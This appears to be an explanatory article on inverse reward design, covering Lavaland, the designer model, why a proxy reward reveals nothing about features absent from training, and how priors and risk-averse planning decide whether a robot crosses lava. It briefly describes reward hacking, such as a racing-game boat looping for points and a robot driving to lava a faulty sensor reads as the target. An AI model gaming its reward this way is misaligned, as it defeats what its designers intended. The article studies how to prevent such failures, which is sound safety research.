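# Unseen features and latent hazards in inverse reward design

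## What is inverse reward design?

Inverse reward design is a method for inferring what the designer of an artificial agent wants from the reward function the designer wrote. A reward function assigns a number to each thing an agent might do, and the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest total. The method treats the written function only as evidence about the designer's goal, whereas ordinarily the function defines the goal. The designer is fallible and wrote the function with particular situations in mind, so it is a good guide to the designer's wishes in those situations but may be a poor one elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and a small simulated world, Lavaland, for testing it.

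### Alice, Rob and the lava

The paper opens with an engineer, Alice, who is building a mobile robot called Rob to drive to a target. She expects the ground to be grass or dirt path, so she trains a perception system to recognise these terrains and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. This works in her tests, but once deployed, Rob encounters lava, which Alice never considered. The perception system gives the lava a meaningless label, so the reward based on that label is arbitrary, and Rob may drive straight in.

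Rob plans correctly here, since it maximises exactly the reward Alice wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues class the accident as a negative side effect, which is harm that follows when a reward leaves out something that matters, as King Midas's wish left out his food and his family. They distinguish this from reward hacking, where an agent collects reward without doing the job, like the boat in a racing game that looped in place to gather points instead of winning the race. No designer can foresee and penalise every possible misbehaviour, though doing so would prevent both problems.

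Rob also knows that Alice's tests contained no lava. Adding a heavy lava penalty to her reward would not have changed his driving in those tests, so her reward is not evidence that she is indifferent to lava. People reason similarly about language. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. That conclusion depends on the speaker having had a reason to choose the other sentence. Alice had a reason to get the number for grass right, because her tests included grass and a bad number would have shown up in Rob's driving, but she had no such reason to write anything about lava.

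### Features, weights and trajectories

The formal version starts from a "world model", which is an environment without rewards. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a fixed number of steps. Adding a reward function turns it into a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task that takes many steps. A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete run through the environment.

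A feature is a measured property of a state, such as "this cell is grass". Adding up each feature along a trajectory gives its feature counts, a list of numbers written φ(ξ). A linear reward function multiplies each count by a weight and adds the results:

$$r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice gives +10 for reaching the target, −1 for each dirt cell and −3 for each grass cell. A route over eight dirt cells to the target earns 10 − 8 = 2. A shorter route over four dirt cells and two grass cells earns 10 − 4 − 6 = 0. Rob takes the longer route, as Alice would want. Now suppose Rob is on a map where a route to the target crosses three dirt cells and three lava cells, and the weight on lava is left at zero. That route earns 10 − 3 = 7, more than any other. Because every other kind of ground has a negative weight, a weight of zero makes lava the most attractive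 ground on the map. If Alice's true weight on lava is −50, the route's true reward is −143.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

Alice faces a reward design problem with four parts: the true reward, which expresses what she wants; the training environment, where she believes the robot will act; a set of proxy rewards she could write down; and an agent model, which gives the probability that the robot follows each trajectory when given a particular proxy. She has to pick the proxy whose resulting behaviour scores best under the true reward.

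Singh, Lewis and Barto, who first set out this problem, observed that an agent with limited abilities may do better with a reward that differs from its designer's own measure of success. In inverse reward design, the proxy instead differs from the true reward because the designer is limited and makes mistakes. *RDA* (2026) extends the original formulation to designers who state the task as an instruction in text or video.

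In the inverse problem, the robot knows the proxy but not the true reward. It also has the training environment, the set of proxies Alice chose from, the agent model and a space of possible true rewards, and it has to infer which of those rewards she had in mind. The set of proxies can differ from the space of true rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) points out that the proxy may be a simple linear function while the true reward belongs to a richer family, provided that Bayesian inference over that family is feasible. Alice has to supply her training environment along with her proxy, because the robot can infer little from the proxy alone about what she left untested.

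Inverse reward design is related to the better-known inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, Hadfield-Menell described planning as producing a trajectory from a problem and its reward, and inverse reinforcement learning as the reverse. Inverse reward design also infers a reward function, but from a reward that somebody wrote. Hadfield-Menell counts it among assistance games, models in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

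Although the proxy is only evidence, writing one is often the easiest way for Alice to tell Rob what behaviour she wants. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints. Nobody can demonstrate good motion by driving the motors directly, but a person can write down a reward and let an optimiser find the motion.

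### The designer model

To draw conclusions from the proxy, the robot needs a theory of how designers choose proxies. The paper's Assumption 1 is that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it produces better behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. The proxy's performance in other environments does not affect this likelihood.

Write w* for the true weights, w̃ for the proxy weights and M̃ for the training environment. The designer model is then

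$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

To evaluate the expression for a possible proxy, we first let the robot plan with that proxy in the training environment, which gives a distribution π over trajectories. The paper uses the maximum-entropy distribution, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward under the proxy. High-reward trajectories are therefore much more probable than low-reward ones, but none is impossible. The average of the feature counts over this distribution is φ̃. The last step is to score φ̃ with the true weights, multiply the score by β, and take the exponential.

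The number β measures how good Alice is at reward design. Suppose one proxy leads Rob down the training route above that is worth 2 under the true reward, and another leads him down the route worth 0. With β = 0, Alice is equally likely to write either. The better proxy is about 2.7 times as likely with β = 0.5, about 7.4 times with β = 1 and about 400 times with β = 3. In the limit of infinite β, she always writes one of the best proxies available. The effect of β depends on the scale of the weights, since doubling every true weight has the same effect as doubling β. Mindermann and colleagues, who used β = 0.5 with weights between −9 and 9, warn that setting β too low wastes information and setting it too high can lead to overfitting.

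Bayes' rule turns the model round. Before it sees the proxy, the robot has a prior P(w), the probabilities it gives to the possible true rewards. Afterwards it has the posterior

$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int_{\tilde w} \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right) d\tilde w$$

The φ̃ in the numerator comes from the proxy Alice wrote, while the φ̃ inside the integral changes with each proxy she might have written instead.

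Without the normalising constant Z̃(w), the inference would go wrong. If every possible trajectory reaches the target exactly once, a candidate true reward that gives +1,000 for the target has a far larger numerator than one that gives +10, although Alice's choice of proxy is no evidence for the larger figure. Z̃(w) grows by the same factor and cancels the advantage. The resulting ratio measures how well Alice's proxy did under the candidate reward relative to the other proxies she could have chosen. For the same reason, adding a constant to the features throughout the training environment does not change the posterior.

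Z̃(w) is hard to compute because it is an integral over all possible proxies, and each proxy requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do. Mindermann and colleagues save some work by storing the behaviour for each proxy and reusing it for every candidate true reward. Even so, they cut their set of rewards from a million to ten thousand to make the exact calculation feasible, although their tasks were simple simulations. Statisticians call this kind of problem doubly intractable. Sampling methods for Bayesian inference compare candidates in pairs, so an unknown constant shared by all candidates cancels out, but Z̃(w) differs between candidates and does not cancel.

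### Two approximations

One way round the obstacle is to replace the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies:

$$\hat Z(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, w^\top \phi_i} \;+\; e^{\beta\, w^\top \phi_w}$$

Here φ_i denotes the feature counts from planning with the sampled weights w_i, and φ_w denotes those from planning with the candidate w. This form appears in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation. Earlier versions contain errors in the term for the candidate. The preprint by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues omits the exponential, and their NeurIPS paper includes it but omits β.

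The team added the candidate's own term because it improved results in practice, and the dissertation gives a likely reason. No behaviour can score higher under w than the behaviour planned for w, so no term in the sum is larger than the candidate's own, and the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials. Without that term, a sample containing only poor proxies would make Ẑ(w) much too small, and the candidate would look far more probable than it is. Including the term requires solving a new planning problem for every candidate, whereas the behaviour for the sampled proxies needs computing only once.

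The other approximation drops the alternative proxies and integrates over trajectories:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int_\xi \exp\left(w^\top \phi(\xi)\right) d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This constant comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, where the probability that an expert demonstrates trajectory ξ is exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) divided by the integral in the brackets. The probabilities of independent demonstrations multiply, so β demonstrations with average feature counts φ̃ have probability exp(βwᵀφ̃)/Z(w), which has the same numerator as the posterior above.

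The robot plans in the training environment with Alice's proxy, records the average feature counts, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if an expert had given it β demonstrations with those counts. The higher the designer's β, the more demonstrations her proxy counts as. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find it unsurprising that this works, because they see the proxy as only a statement about which behaviour is good in training. With sampled proxies, the constant is computed by comparing Alice's choice with other rewards she could have written, while the constant from inverse reinforcement learning uses every path the robot could have driven, including paths that no sensible reward would produce.

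*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) covers the case in which Alice writes a separate proxy for each of several training environments. It assumes the proxies are independent given the true reward, so their probabilities under the designer model multiply. It samples from the posterior with the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits candidate rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. In this setting, a feature is unseen only if it is missing from every training environment.

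### The Lavaland experiment

In Lavaland, the story takes place on a grid. Rob moves in four directions over cells of dirt, grass, lava and target, and the true reward favours reaching the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. In the version relevant to unseen features, Rob has an indicator for each of the four terrains, including lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated maps on which neighbouring cells tend to share a terrain, kept the proportions close to these figures so that test maps would have similar amounts of lava, and drew the proxy reward uniformly at random. They measured the share of runs in which Rob touched lava at least once.

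The experiments compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that computed the posterior using one of the two approximations. A robot with a posterior also needs a rule for acting on it. Risk-neutral planning chooses the plan with the highest average reward over the posterior. Risk-averse planning, which the robots with a posterior used, chooses the plan that does best under the worst reward function in the posterior, or under several of the worse ones.

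The robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal one. *Inverse Reward Design* describes the avoidance as reliable in simple problems of this kind. It plots the rates as bars, but the text gives neither the rates nor the number of runs, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. A robot whose reward ignores lava will also often miss it by luck. If lava fell on cells independently, a path of ten cells would touch it about 40% of the time, and clumped terrain lowers that figure.

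The comparison has a more serious limit. The literal robot has a single reward function instead of a posterior, so it also has no spread of rewards to be cautious about. No robot in the experiment combines the posterior with risk-neutral planning. The experiment therefore shows that inference and cautious planning work together in this setting, but not how much each contributed to the avoidance.

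### Unseen features and latent hazards

For convenience, this version of Lavaland gives Rob a lava indicator, which the original story does not have. The indicator read zero on every training cell. Lava is therefore an unseen feature, meaning one that the agent can detect but that never occurred in the training environment. It has its own weight, and the uncertainty about lava is uncertainty about that weight.

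A milder problem arises when a feature occurs in training but never decides Alice's choice. Mindermann and colleagues imagine an agent that buys flights for her. She adjusts its reward for price and stopovers until it picks the right flight, but forgets to penalise overnight flights, which she also dislikes. Because overnight flights were on offer in training, a comparison between two of her less favoured options can still reveal her dislike. Comparing routes on a map without lava could not reveal a dislike of lava. Mindermann and colleagues list features absent from training as a limitation of their method.

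Rob is even worse off in the opening story, because its perception system has categories only for grass, dirt and target, and lava produces strange sensor readings that fit none of them. This is a latent hazard, a danger for which neither the agent nor the proxy reward has a dedicated feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard it as the more realistic case, since a designer who never thought of lava would be unlikely to build a lava detector. They tested it in a separate version of Lavaland where Rob receives 50 raw measurements for each cell. No single weight there sets a penalty for lava, so the penalty has to come from the weights on those measurements, which also determine Alice's rewards for dirt, grass and the target.

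## What does a designed reward reveal about a feature absent from training?

A few lines of algebra show that Alice's proxy gives Rob no information about the lava weight, even when Rob has a lava indicator.

### The lava weight cancels

Split the weights into the lava weight w_L and the remaining weights w_R, and split the feature counts in the same way. The reward of a trajectory is then

$$w^\top \phi(\xi) = w_L\,\phi_L(\xi) + w_R^\top \phi_R(\xi)$$

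Alice's training map has no lava, so φ_L(ξ) is zero for every trajectory and the first term vanishes. The average counts φ̃ produced by her proxy contain no lava either, which reduces the numerator of the posterior to exp(βw_Rᵀφ̃_R). The normalising constant Z̃(w) adds up the same expression over all the proxies Alice might have written. Each of them also sends Rob along lava-free routes, so w_L drops out of every term. What remains is

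$$P(w_L, w_R \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w_R^\top \tilde\phi_R\right)}{\tilde Z(w_R)}\; P(w_R)\; P(w_L \mid w_R)$$

Only the last factor contains the lava weight. If we hold the other weights fixed, we get

$$P(w_L \mid w_R, \tilde w, \tilde M) = P(w_L \mid w_R)$$

For any given values of the other weights, Rob's posterior on the lava weight is therefore the same as its prior. If the prior also treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, Rob's overall posterior on lava equals the prior. In that case, if Rob starts out 20% sure that lava is worth −50 and 80% sure that it is worth 0, Rob will have the same probabilities after studying Alice's proxy.

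The lava weight in the proxy has no effect on Rob's posterior. It could affect the posterior only through his behaviour in training, where it multiplies a count of zero. Alice could write 0, −50 or +1,000 and Rob would compute the same φ̃, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that Rob cannot trust this number. This also means that if Alice did think of lava and wrote a penalty of −50, but left lava off the training map, Rob would ignore her penalty.

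Both approximations preserve the result. Each term in the sampled constant comes from planning on the training map, which has no lava, so a candidate's lava weight cannot change the plan. Rob must reuse one sample of proxies for all candidates, however, because a fresh sample for each would add random differences unrelated to lava. The constant from inverse reinforcement learning integrates over trajectories on the training map, none of which contains lava.

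Rob can learn about a feature only if the behaviours Alice could have produced differ in how much of it they contain. If every route on the training map had to cross exactly one lava cell, he would learn as little about lava as he does when the map has none, because the factor exp(βw_L) would appear in the numerator and in every term of Z̃(w), and cancel. The target weight cancels in the same way when every trajectory reaches the target once.

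Using several training maps, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, does not help if they all lack lava, because none of the likelihoods depends on w_L. A prior usually matters less as data accumulate, but it keeps its influence on a parameter that is "nonidentified", meaning that different values of it predict exactly the same data. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, an econometrics paper, gives this lasting influence as a reason to worry more about a misspecified prior.

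It is a well-known general result in that field that, once we condition on the identified parameters, the data do not revise the prior on a nonidentified one (Florens and Simoni, 2021, *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*). Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, explains that we can still do a Bayesian analysis when the data cannot settle the question, but only by accepting this limitation. He also warns about improper priors, which do not add up to a finite total. A prior that treats every real number as an equally plausible lava weight is improper, and a lava-free map would leave it improper, so Rob would have no usable posterior for lava.

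### When evidence about grass changes beliefs about lava

The result holds for given values of the other weights, and Rob does learn about those in training. If the prior links lava to grass, learning about grass will change Rob's beliefs about lava. Florens and Simoni describe the general case, in which we can learn about a nonidentified parameter from data because the prior makes it depend on an identified one.

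Some priors link the weights of seen and unseen features by fixing the length of the weight vector. One reason to fix it is that multiplying all weights by the same positive number leaves the best route unchanged. Suppose there are only two weights, grass and lava, and their squares must add up to 1. If Rob learns from training that grass is worth −0.6, lava must be worth either −0.8 or +0.8. If grass is worth −0.95, lava must be worth about −0.31 or +0.31. Rob then concludes that lava matters less only because Alice dislikes grass more, although nothing in her behaviour supports that conclusion. The sign of the lava weight remains as uncertain as it was under the prior.

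A correlation in the prior is easier to defend, since designers who dislike one kind of rough ground may tend to dislike others. Suppose the grass and lava weights each have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and their correlation is 0.5. If training then establishes that grass is worth −3, the expected lava weight moves from 0 to −1.5, but its standard deviation shrinks only to 2.6. With a correlation of −0.5, the same evidence about grass would move the expected lava weight to +1.5. Rob cannot learn from Alice's proxy which correlation is right, because that too would require seeing how she treats lava.

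### Lava absent, avoided and crossed

Now suppose Alice's training map does contain lava. A single lava cell lies on the straight route to the target, and a detour around it costs 0.5 in extra dirt. Each proxy she could write leads Rob either straight across or around, with equally many proxies of each kind, and β = 5. Counting rewards relative to the rest of the straight route, crossing is worth w_L and the detour is worth −0.5. The probability that Alice writes a proxy leading to the detour is

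$$P(\text{detour} \mid w_L) = \frac{e^{-0.5\beta}}{e^{-0.5\beta} + e^{\beta w_L}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{5(w_L + 0.5)}}$$

This comes to 0.92 if the true lava weight is −1, 0.08 if it is 0, and 0.0006 if it is +1. If Rob starts with equal probabilities for these three values, Bayes' rule gives the following posteriors:

| What happens in training | Lava is −1 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
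| The proxy leads around the lava | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.0006 |
| The proxy leads across the lava | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The map has no lava | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last row replaces the lava cell with ground that carries no extra penalty. The probability of the detour is 0.08 however Alice values lava, so her route gives no evidence for any of the three values over the others. A different β would not change this row, but it would change the other two. With β = 1, the probability of a detour when lava is worth −1 falls to 0.62, and avoidance becomes much weaker evidence.

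When the route avoids lava, Rob can infer that lava is probably worse than the detour, but can infer little about how much worse. The detour is practically certain with a lava weight of −50 and has a 92% probability with a weight of −1, so seeing it raises the odds of −50 against −1 by only about 8%. If the detour on a later map reduces the reward by 10, the route Alice would want depends on which of those weights is right, and Rob must rely on its prior. When the route crosses lava, a weight below −0.5 becomes unlikely, but Rob can barely distinguish harmless lava from attractive lava.

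In this example, using the constant from inverse reinforcement learning changes the inference from a crossing. Alice's proxy then counts as five demonstrations by a somewhat erratic driver, who would take the detour 38% of the time if lava were worth 0. Five crossings in a row suggest that the driver likes lava, so the posterior probability that lava is worth +1 rises to 0.78. If the proxy leads to the detour instead, the two methods give nearly the same posterior.

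### Two sensors that agree in training

A second Lavaland experiment models reward hacking. Rob has two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target, making six features in all. Both sensors are correct everywhere on the training map. On the test map, the first sensor reads lava as grass, and the second reads it as the target. The two sensors correspond to points and winning in the boat-racing game.

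Take one terrain, such as the target, and let a and b be the weights on the two sensors' indicators for it. Their contribution to the reward is

$$a\phi_1 + b\phi_2 = \frac{a+b}{2}(\phi_1 + \phi_2) + \frac{a-b}{2}(\phi_1 - \phi_2)$$

The sensors always agree in training, so φ₁ − φ₂ is zero. Disagreement between them is therefore an unseen feature, like lava, and its weight cancels for the same reason. Rob can learn the sum a + b but not how Alice would divide it between the two sensors.

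Suppose training establishes that the two target weights add up to 10 and the two grass weights to −3. A lava cell then earns 10, the same as the target, if Alice's proxy puts all the weight on the second sensor, and −3 if it puts all the weight on the first. The cell earns −20 if the target weights are +30 on the first sensor and −20 on the second, which also add up to 10, and the grass weight is all on the second sensor. All of these rewards produce the same behaviour in training. Rob has learned only that the proxy gives no reason to prefer the second sensor, and he still doesn't know that the sensor is faulty.

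A robot that takes the proxy literally may drive to a lava cell that is closer than the real target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots combining the posterior with risk-averse planning drove to lava less often. In their example map, such a robot drives to a target on which both sensors agree. The paper is inconsistent about which sensor the proxy uses. The account above follows the main text because, under the figure caption's version, a literal robot would see the lava as grass and have no reason to approach it.

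### Is the designer's silence evidence?

In the 2017 model, Alice's lava weight cannot affect the posterior, so we cannot infer from her not mentioning lava that she doesn't mind it. Otherwise, one might argue that because she penalised grass, she would have penalised lava too if she minded it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend their approach by comparing it with models of how people interpret language. These models start with an imaginary literal listener, who takes words at their dictionary meaning. A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and the actual listener infers from the words what the speaker meant. A robot that simply obeys the proxy corresponds to the literal listener, Alice to the speaker, and Rob, with its posterior, to the actual listener.

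The comparison supports their treatment of lava, because people draw conclusions from an omission mainly when they think the speaker knew enough to say more. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, tested this with stories about three objects. In one, letters to Laura's company almost always contain cheques, and three letters have arrived. Laura says how many she has looked at and reports that "some" contain cheques. Fifty participants divided an imaginary $100 among the possible totals. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet less on three cheques than on two, as if she had said "some but not all". When she had looked at only one or two, this difference disappeared. (The analysis excluded answers from people who doubted that Laura knew as much, or as little, as the story implied.)

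In one case from a second experiment, which used numbers, Laura has looked at two of three letters and says that one contains a cheque. Participants bet less on a total of three than on one, because Laura would have said "two" if both letters she opened had contained cheques. They did not bet significantly less on two than on one, since the unopened letter might contain a cheque. Her statement was evidence about the letters she had opened, but not about the third. Alice's case is very close to this one, because she has looked at grass and dirt but not at lava.

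*Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes the same condition in perception. A shopper who smells no durian, a famously pungent fruit, can conclude that the shop has none only if the shopper's nose works. Similarly, Rob could treat the missing penalty as permission only if it believed that Alice would have written one if she had minded.

Under other models of the designer, the omission is informative. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. Such a designer might write down each true weight with a random error, whether or not the feature occurs in training. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 3, and Rob's prior for the lava weight has a mean of −5 and the same standard deviation. If the designer writes a weight of zero for lava, Rob's expected weight would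 move from −5 to −2.5. This model would be reasonable for a designer who had thought about every feature on the list, but in the opening story Alice had never thought about lava.

A designer may also know that Rob will meet lava even though the training map has none. Suppose Alice expects the lava cell and detour from the earlier calculation, and that Rob will cross the lava if its weight is zero but take the detour if she penalizes it. Leaving the weight at zero is then equivalent to choosing the crossing, and it lowers the probability that lava is worth −1 from 0.33 to 0.04. If Rob is unsure whether she knew about the lava, and an unaware designer always leaves the weight at zero, the probability falls only to 0.31 when Rob thinks there is a 10% chance she knew, to 0.22 at 50%, and to 0.08 at 90%. An explicit penalty would also be evidence in this model, because only a designer who had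 thought of lava would write one.

The danger is that a listener will assume a speaker is thinking further ahead than they are. Sumers, Hawkins, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, studied this in simulations of a speaker who teaches a listener to pick mushrooms. The speaker can name a mushroom to pick or state the value of a feature, such as being blue. A short-sighted speaker considers only the patch in front of them, like the designer in inverse reward design, while a far-sighted one also considers patches the listener will meet later. A listener that knows how far ahead the speaker is thinking can learn even about features the speaker did not mention.

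A listener that wrongly believed a short-sighted speaker was thinking ahead did worse on later patches than one that took the words literally. A short-sighted speaker may exaggerate a feature's value to get the right mushroom picked now, and the listener then mistakes the exaggeration for general advice. Rob would make a similar mistake if it took Alice's silence about lava as approval, assuming she had considered it.

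Trusting a teacher's selection also has a drawback for human learners. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) watched children play with a toy after an adult had deliberately taught them one of its functions. They compared this with conditions that included an interrupted lesson and a naive adult, and concluded that teaching makes learning efficient but leaves children less likely to discover anything new.

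Sumers and colleagues avoided the worst outcome by having the listener infer the speaker's foresight and the reward together, starting from equal probabilities for six possible horizons. This listener drew more cautious conclusions but no longer did worse than the literal listener. They tested this only with simulated speakers, so we don't yet know how well a robot could use a real designer's reward to infer what that designer had considered.

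## How does the prior decide whether the agent crosses lava?

Alice's proxy gives Rob no information about the lava weight, so he still has only his prior over that weight when he reaches his first lava cell. His decision there depends on this prior and on his planning rule. We can isolate the effect of the prior by keeping the map fixed and changing only the prior.

### One lava cell and a detour

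Suppose Rob's test map has the single lava cell and the detour from the earlier example, so crossing is worth w_L and the detour is worth −0.5. Suppose also that training has determined every other weight and that the prior treats the lava weight as independent of them. Rob's posterior for the lava weight is then the same as his prior.

A risk-neutral agent crosses if its average lava weight is above −0.5. The risk-averse agent in this example draws 10 lava weights at random from the posterior and judges each route by the worst of them, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did in Lavaland. The detour scores −0.5 whatever the samples are, so the agent takes it if at least one of the 10 falls below −0.5. If a single sample does so with probability p, then

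$$P(\text{avoid}) = 1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

Here are the results for four priors:

| Prior on the lava weight | Average | p | Risk-neutral agent | Chance that the worst-of-10 agent avoids lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: uniform on −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | crosses | 0.94 |
| B: 90% at zero, the rest uniform on −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.025 | crosses | 0.22 |
| C: uniform on −2 to 0 | −1 | 0.75 | avoids | over 0.999 |
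| D: uniform on −0.4 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 | crosses | 0 |

Under prior A, a quarter of the range lies below −0.5. The chance that 10 samples all miss that quarter is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 0.06, so the risk-averse agent nearly always takes the detour. Prior B would suit a designer who thinks most unfamiliar ground makes no difference. Only one sample in 40 falls below −0.5, so Rob, following the same cautious rule, crosses the lava 78% of the time. Under prior C, unfamiliar ground is never better than neutral, and even the risk-neutral agent takes the detour. Prior D rules out any weight below −0.4, so a detour that lowers the reward by 0.5 never looks worthwhile.

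This calculation does not use the true lava weight. If that weight is −50, crossing gives Alice 49.5 less reward than the detour would, but with prior D Rob still crosses every time under either rule.

### Centre, width and shape

The risk-neutral agent uses only the average of the prior to decide whether to cross. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this: given a distribution over reward functions, the policy with the lowest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that an agent planning this way ignores the uncertainty that the inference was meant to supply. With prior A, the average reward for crossing lava is zero however much lava there is, so the risk-neutral agent would cross a hundred cells of it to save 0.5. It would still cross if the prior were widened to run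 from −1,000 to 1,000, because the average would still be zero. In our single-cell example, it would stop crossing if the average moved from −0.49 to −0.51, since the expected penalty would then exceed the 0.5 saved.

With Prior C, a robot may avoid lava only because the prior has a low average. Its success in an experiment would then be no evidence that a cautious planning rule works.

If the prior's mean stays fixed, its width affects only the risk-averse agent. With a uniform prior from -0.4 to 0.4, the worst-of-10 agent never avoids the lava. It avoids the lava with probability 0.58 when the range is ±0.6, 0.94 at ±1, and 0.99 at ±2. Widening the prior further has almost no effect, because p cannot exceed one half when the prior is symmetric about zero.

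Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design will do badly unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. In their example, a robot perceives terrain only as red, green and blue values, and there may be no linear reward on those values that comes close to what Alice wants. Prior D fails for a simpler reason. The reward has the right form, but the range is too narrow.

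Prior A also excludes a weight of −50, yet the risk-averse agent usually avoids the lava, because it needs only one sample below −0.5, however far that sample is from the true weight. But if the detour reduces reward by 1.5, no sample from prior A can justify it, even though it would be well worth taking for lava with a weight of −50. Longer stretches of lava make the agent more likely to take the detour. If the straight route crosses two lava cells and the detour still reduces reward by 0.5, the risk-averse agent with prior D avoids the lava with probability 0.87, because any weight below −0.25 is now low enough.

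The prior's shape affects the chance that the agent avoids lava, even when the average and standard deviation are fixed. Prior A has a standard deviation of about 0.58 and gives a 0.94 chance of avoidance. A normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation lowers that chance to 0.88, and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, lowers it to 0.80. If we put 90% of the probability at exactly zero and stretch the rest until the standard deviation matches, the chance drops to 0.35. Ten samples often miss a danger that has a low probability under the prior, no matter how severe it is.

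An extreme case reverses the usual order of the two agents. Suppose Rob is 99% sure that lava is worth 0 and gives a 1% chance to −100. The average is −1, so a risk-neutral agent that computes it exactly takes the detour. The worst-of-10 agent draws the value −100 at least once only about 10% of the time, and otherwise it sees 10 zeros and drives across. (A larger sample would catch the danger more often.)

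### What caution costs when the prior is right

Risk-averse planning also keeps Rob away from good things, such as what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". Under prior A, new terrain is as likely to be worth +1 as −1, and the cautious agent avoids it either way. If terrain weights were in fact spread evenly over that range, crossing would be better, earning 0 on average compared with −0.5 for the detour. The main reason for caution is therefore that the prior may be wrong.

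A recent experiment in inverse reinforcement learning is consistent with this. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) generated 100 grid worlds of 64 cells, drew each cell's reward from a normal distribution, and gave their learners five short demonstrations that together visited at most 25 cells. They then compared plans made for the average reward with cautious plans made for the worst 10% of the posterior. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, their most accurate inference method scored 75.4 with the average and 75.8 with the cautious rule, a difference well within the error. With their own faster approximation, the cautious rule did slightly worse, scoring 66.9 against 70.8.

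The accurate method produced well-calibrated posteriors, whose 90% intervals contained 89% of the true rewards. Rob's posterior over lava's weight is not guaranteed to be calibrated, because the true weight was not drawn from his prior.

Bajgar and colleagues also used the learner's posterior to score the policy that is best under the true reward. Its average reward over the posterior was 64, well below the 112 of the policy planned for that average. Judged by the worst 10%, it earned −4. The truly best policy does not avoid cells the learner is uncertain about, because some of them are in fact good. A robot that refuses to enter those cells will miss some of the best routes.

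### Priors in use

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not state which prior over weights their Lavaland robots used. This matters because, as the four priors above show, the same inference and planning rule can produce anything from near-certain avoidance of lava to none at all, depending on the prior.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors for inverse reinforcement learning, depending on what the designer expects. For a designer who is "completely agnostic", they propose a uniform distribution from −R_max to R_max for the reward of each state. In Rob's case, an agnostic designer who sets R_max to 1 gets prior A, and one who sets it to 0.4 gets prior D. The choice of R_max matters because the agent weighs the lava penalty against the dirt penalty, which training has already fixed.

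Where most states have negligible rewards, Ramachandran and Amir prefer a normal or Laplace prior centred on zero. For planning tasks with many poor states and a few valuable ones, they suggest a U-shaped prior with peaks at both ends of the range. Over the range −1 to 1, this U-shaped prior would make the worst-of-10 agent avoid our lava cell with probability 0.98. None of these priors is unreasonable in general, but a designer who picks a normal or Laplace prior because most terrain hardly matters will, without considering lava, make Rob more likely to cross it.

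An agent can plan from a prior alone, without a proxy or demonstration. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the example of a factory whose machines age in four stages. At each stage, the factory can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of replacement has a normal prior. The cost of doing nothing has a gamma prior, with a low average but a long tail that grows as the machine ages. The risk-neutral policy never replaces anything. A policy that plans for the worst 1% of the distribution, estimated from 2,000 sampled cost functions, always replaces parts at the last stage and sometimes does so at the second and third. The cautious policy replaces parts because of the long tail, just as Rob takes the detour because a quarter of prior A lies below −0.5.

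### A robot that had never seen mud

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot in Rob's position, with mud in place of lava. The method borrows the idea of risk aversion from inverse reward design but learns the reward from demonstrations instead of a written proxy. A person drove a simulated ground vehicle around a mud-free part of a virtual village, staying almost entirely on asphalt and off the grass. The robot then had to reach set goals on three test maps with mud.

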